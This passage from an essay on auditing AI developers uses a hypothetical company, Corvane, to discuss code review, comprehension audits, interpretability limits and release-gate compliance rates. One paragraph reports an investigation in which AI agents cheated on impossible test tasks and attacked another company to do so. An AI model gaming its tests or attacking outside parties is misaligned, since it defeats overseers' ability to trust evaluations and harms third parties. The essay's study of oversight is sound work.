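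An auditor who checked only whether a review took place would have found no change in the first row. Judging by their comments, reviewers now seem to pay less attention to each line. Comments per line fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46 percent for the others. The amount of code nearly tripled, so the rate would have fallen to about 35 percent if reviewers had written the same number of comments as before.

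But comments are an imperfect measure of attention. The line counts include automatically generated files, which rarely need comments, and a careful reviewer may find nothing to say about good code. Reviewers may also discuss the work elsewhere.

Bodkin and colleagues caution that open-source projects differ from private work at frontier developers. For example, open-source contributors may have reasons to hide their use of AI. Frontier developers also use AI much more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that it writes at least 75 percent of their new code. Their staff could have even less time to review each line, or they may have better tools and more reviewers. One OpenAI researcher wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore, but one statement doesn't show how common this is.

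Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide better evidence that AI use can reduce understanding. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and finding errors. To find out whether a reviewer understood a change, Corvane's auditor would have to ask them about it, as in a comprehension audit.

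### When nobody can explain the model

Even if Corvane's staff do everything right, it may be that nobody can explain why the finished model refuses one request and accepts another that is almost the same. Doing everything right here means that someone who understands the code and can explain what it does reviews each recipe change, the tests finish on time, and the approver reads the results before signing.

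Engineers write the program that trains a model, but nobody individually chooses the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives better answers. Bodkin and colleagues cite Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, who point out that designers don't write the model's behaviour into the code and can't yet work it out from the code and the trained numbers. For instance, a reviewer can confirm that a filter removes documents about explosives without knowing what the model will learn from the documents that remain.

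Nuclear plant operators also have to show that they understand their equipment, but the principles behind that equipment are well established. No comparable theory exists for large AI models, so the comprehension audit requires developers to show only what the field already understands. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems under which Anthropic and OpenAI are both certified, covers whether management processes exist, not what staff understand.

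The Hugging Face investigation had the same limit. The investigators could read what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, and they knew that many of the test's tasks were impossible, which had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But they couldn't determine how training had produced models that would attack another company to cheat. One researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some cases, but the agreed scope didn't allow the investigators to pursue this.

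A release gate can work without an explanation if the tests detect dangerous behaviour and staff act on the results. Suppose Corvane's tests detect a dangerous capability 70 percent of the time, and staff follow the gate for 95 percent of releases, regardless of what the tests would find. The gate then stops 66.5 percent of dangerous models. Perfect compliance would raise this to only 70 percent, while tests that detected 90 percent of dangerous capabilities would raise it to 85.5 percent.

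The process auditor can measure the 95 percent compliance rate. She can't obtain the tests' 70 percent detection rate from Corvane's approvals, and that figure may be very uncertain because nobody has a complete list of dangerous behaviours to try the tests on. She can still report that Corvane ran the tests it promised on the model it released, that someone with authority saw the results in time, and that the company stopped when a result crossed its limit. If she found that compliance was only 40 percent, the gate would stop only 28 percent of dangerous models, and improving compliance would be the obvious priority.

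A good process can also require staff to record what they don't understand. Corvane could have each approver list any unexplained test results, state why release is acceptable anyway, and name someone to monitor the model for related problems. The auditor could check each approval for these entries and compare them with the test logs. If none of the 40 approvals listed an unexplained result, she would have good reason to doubt the forms.
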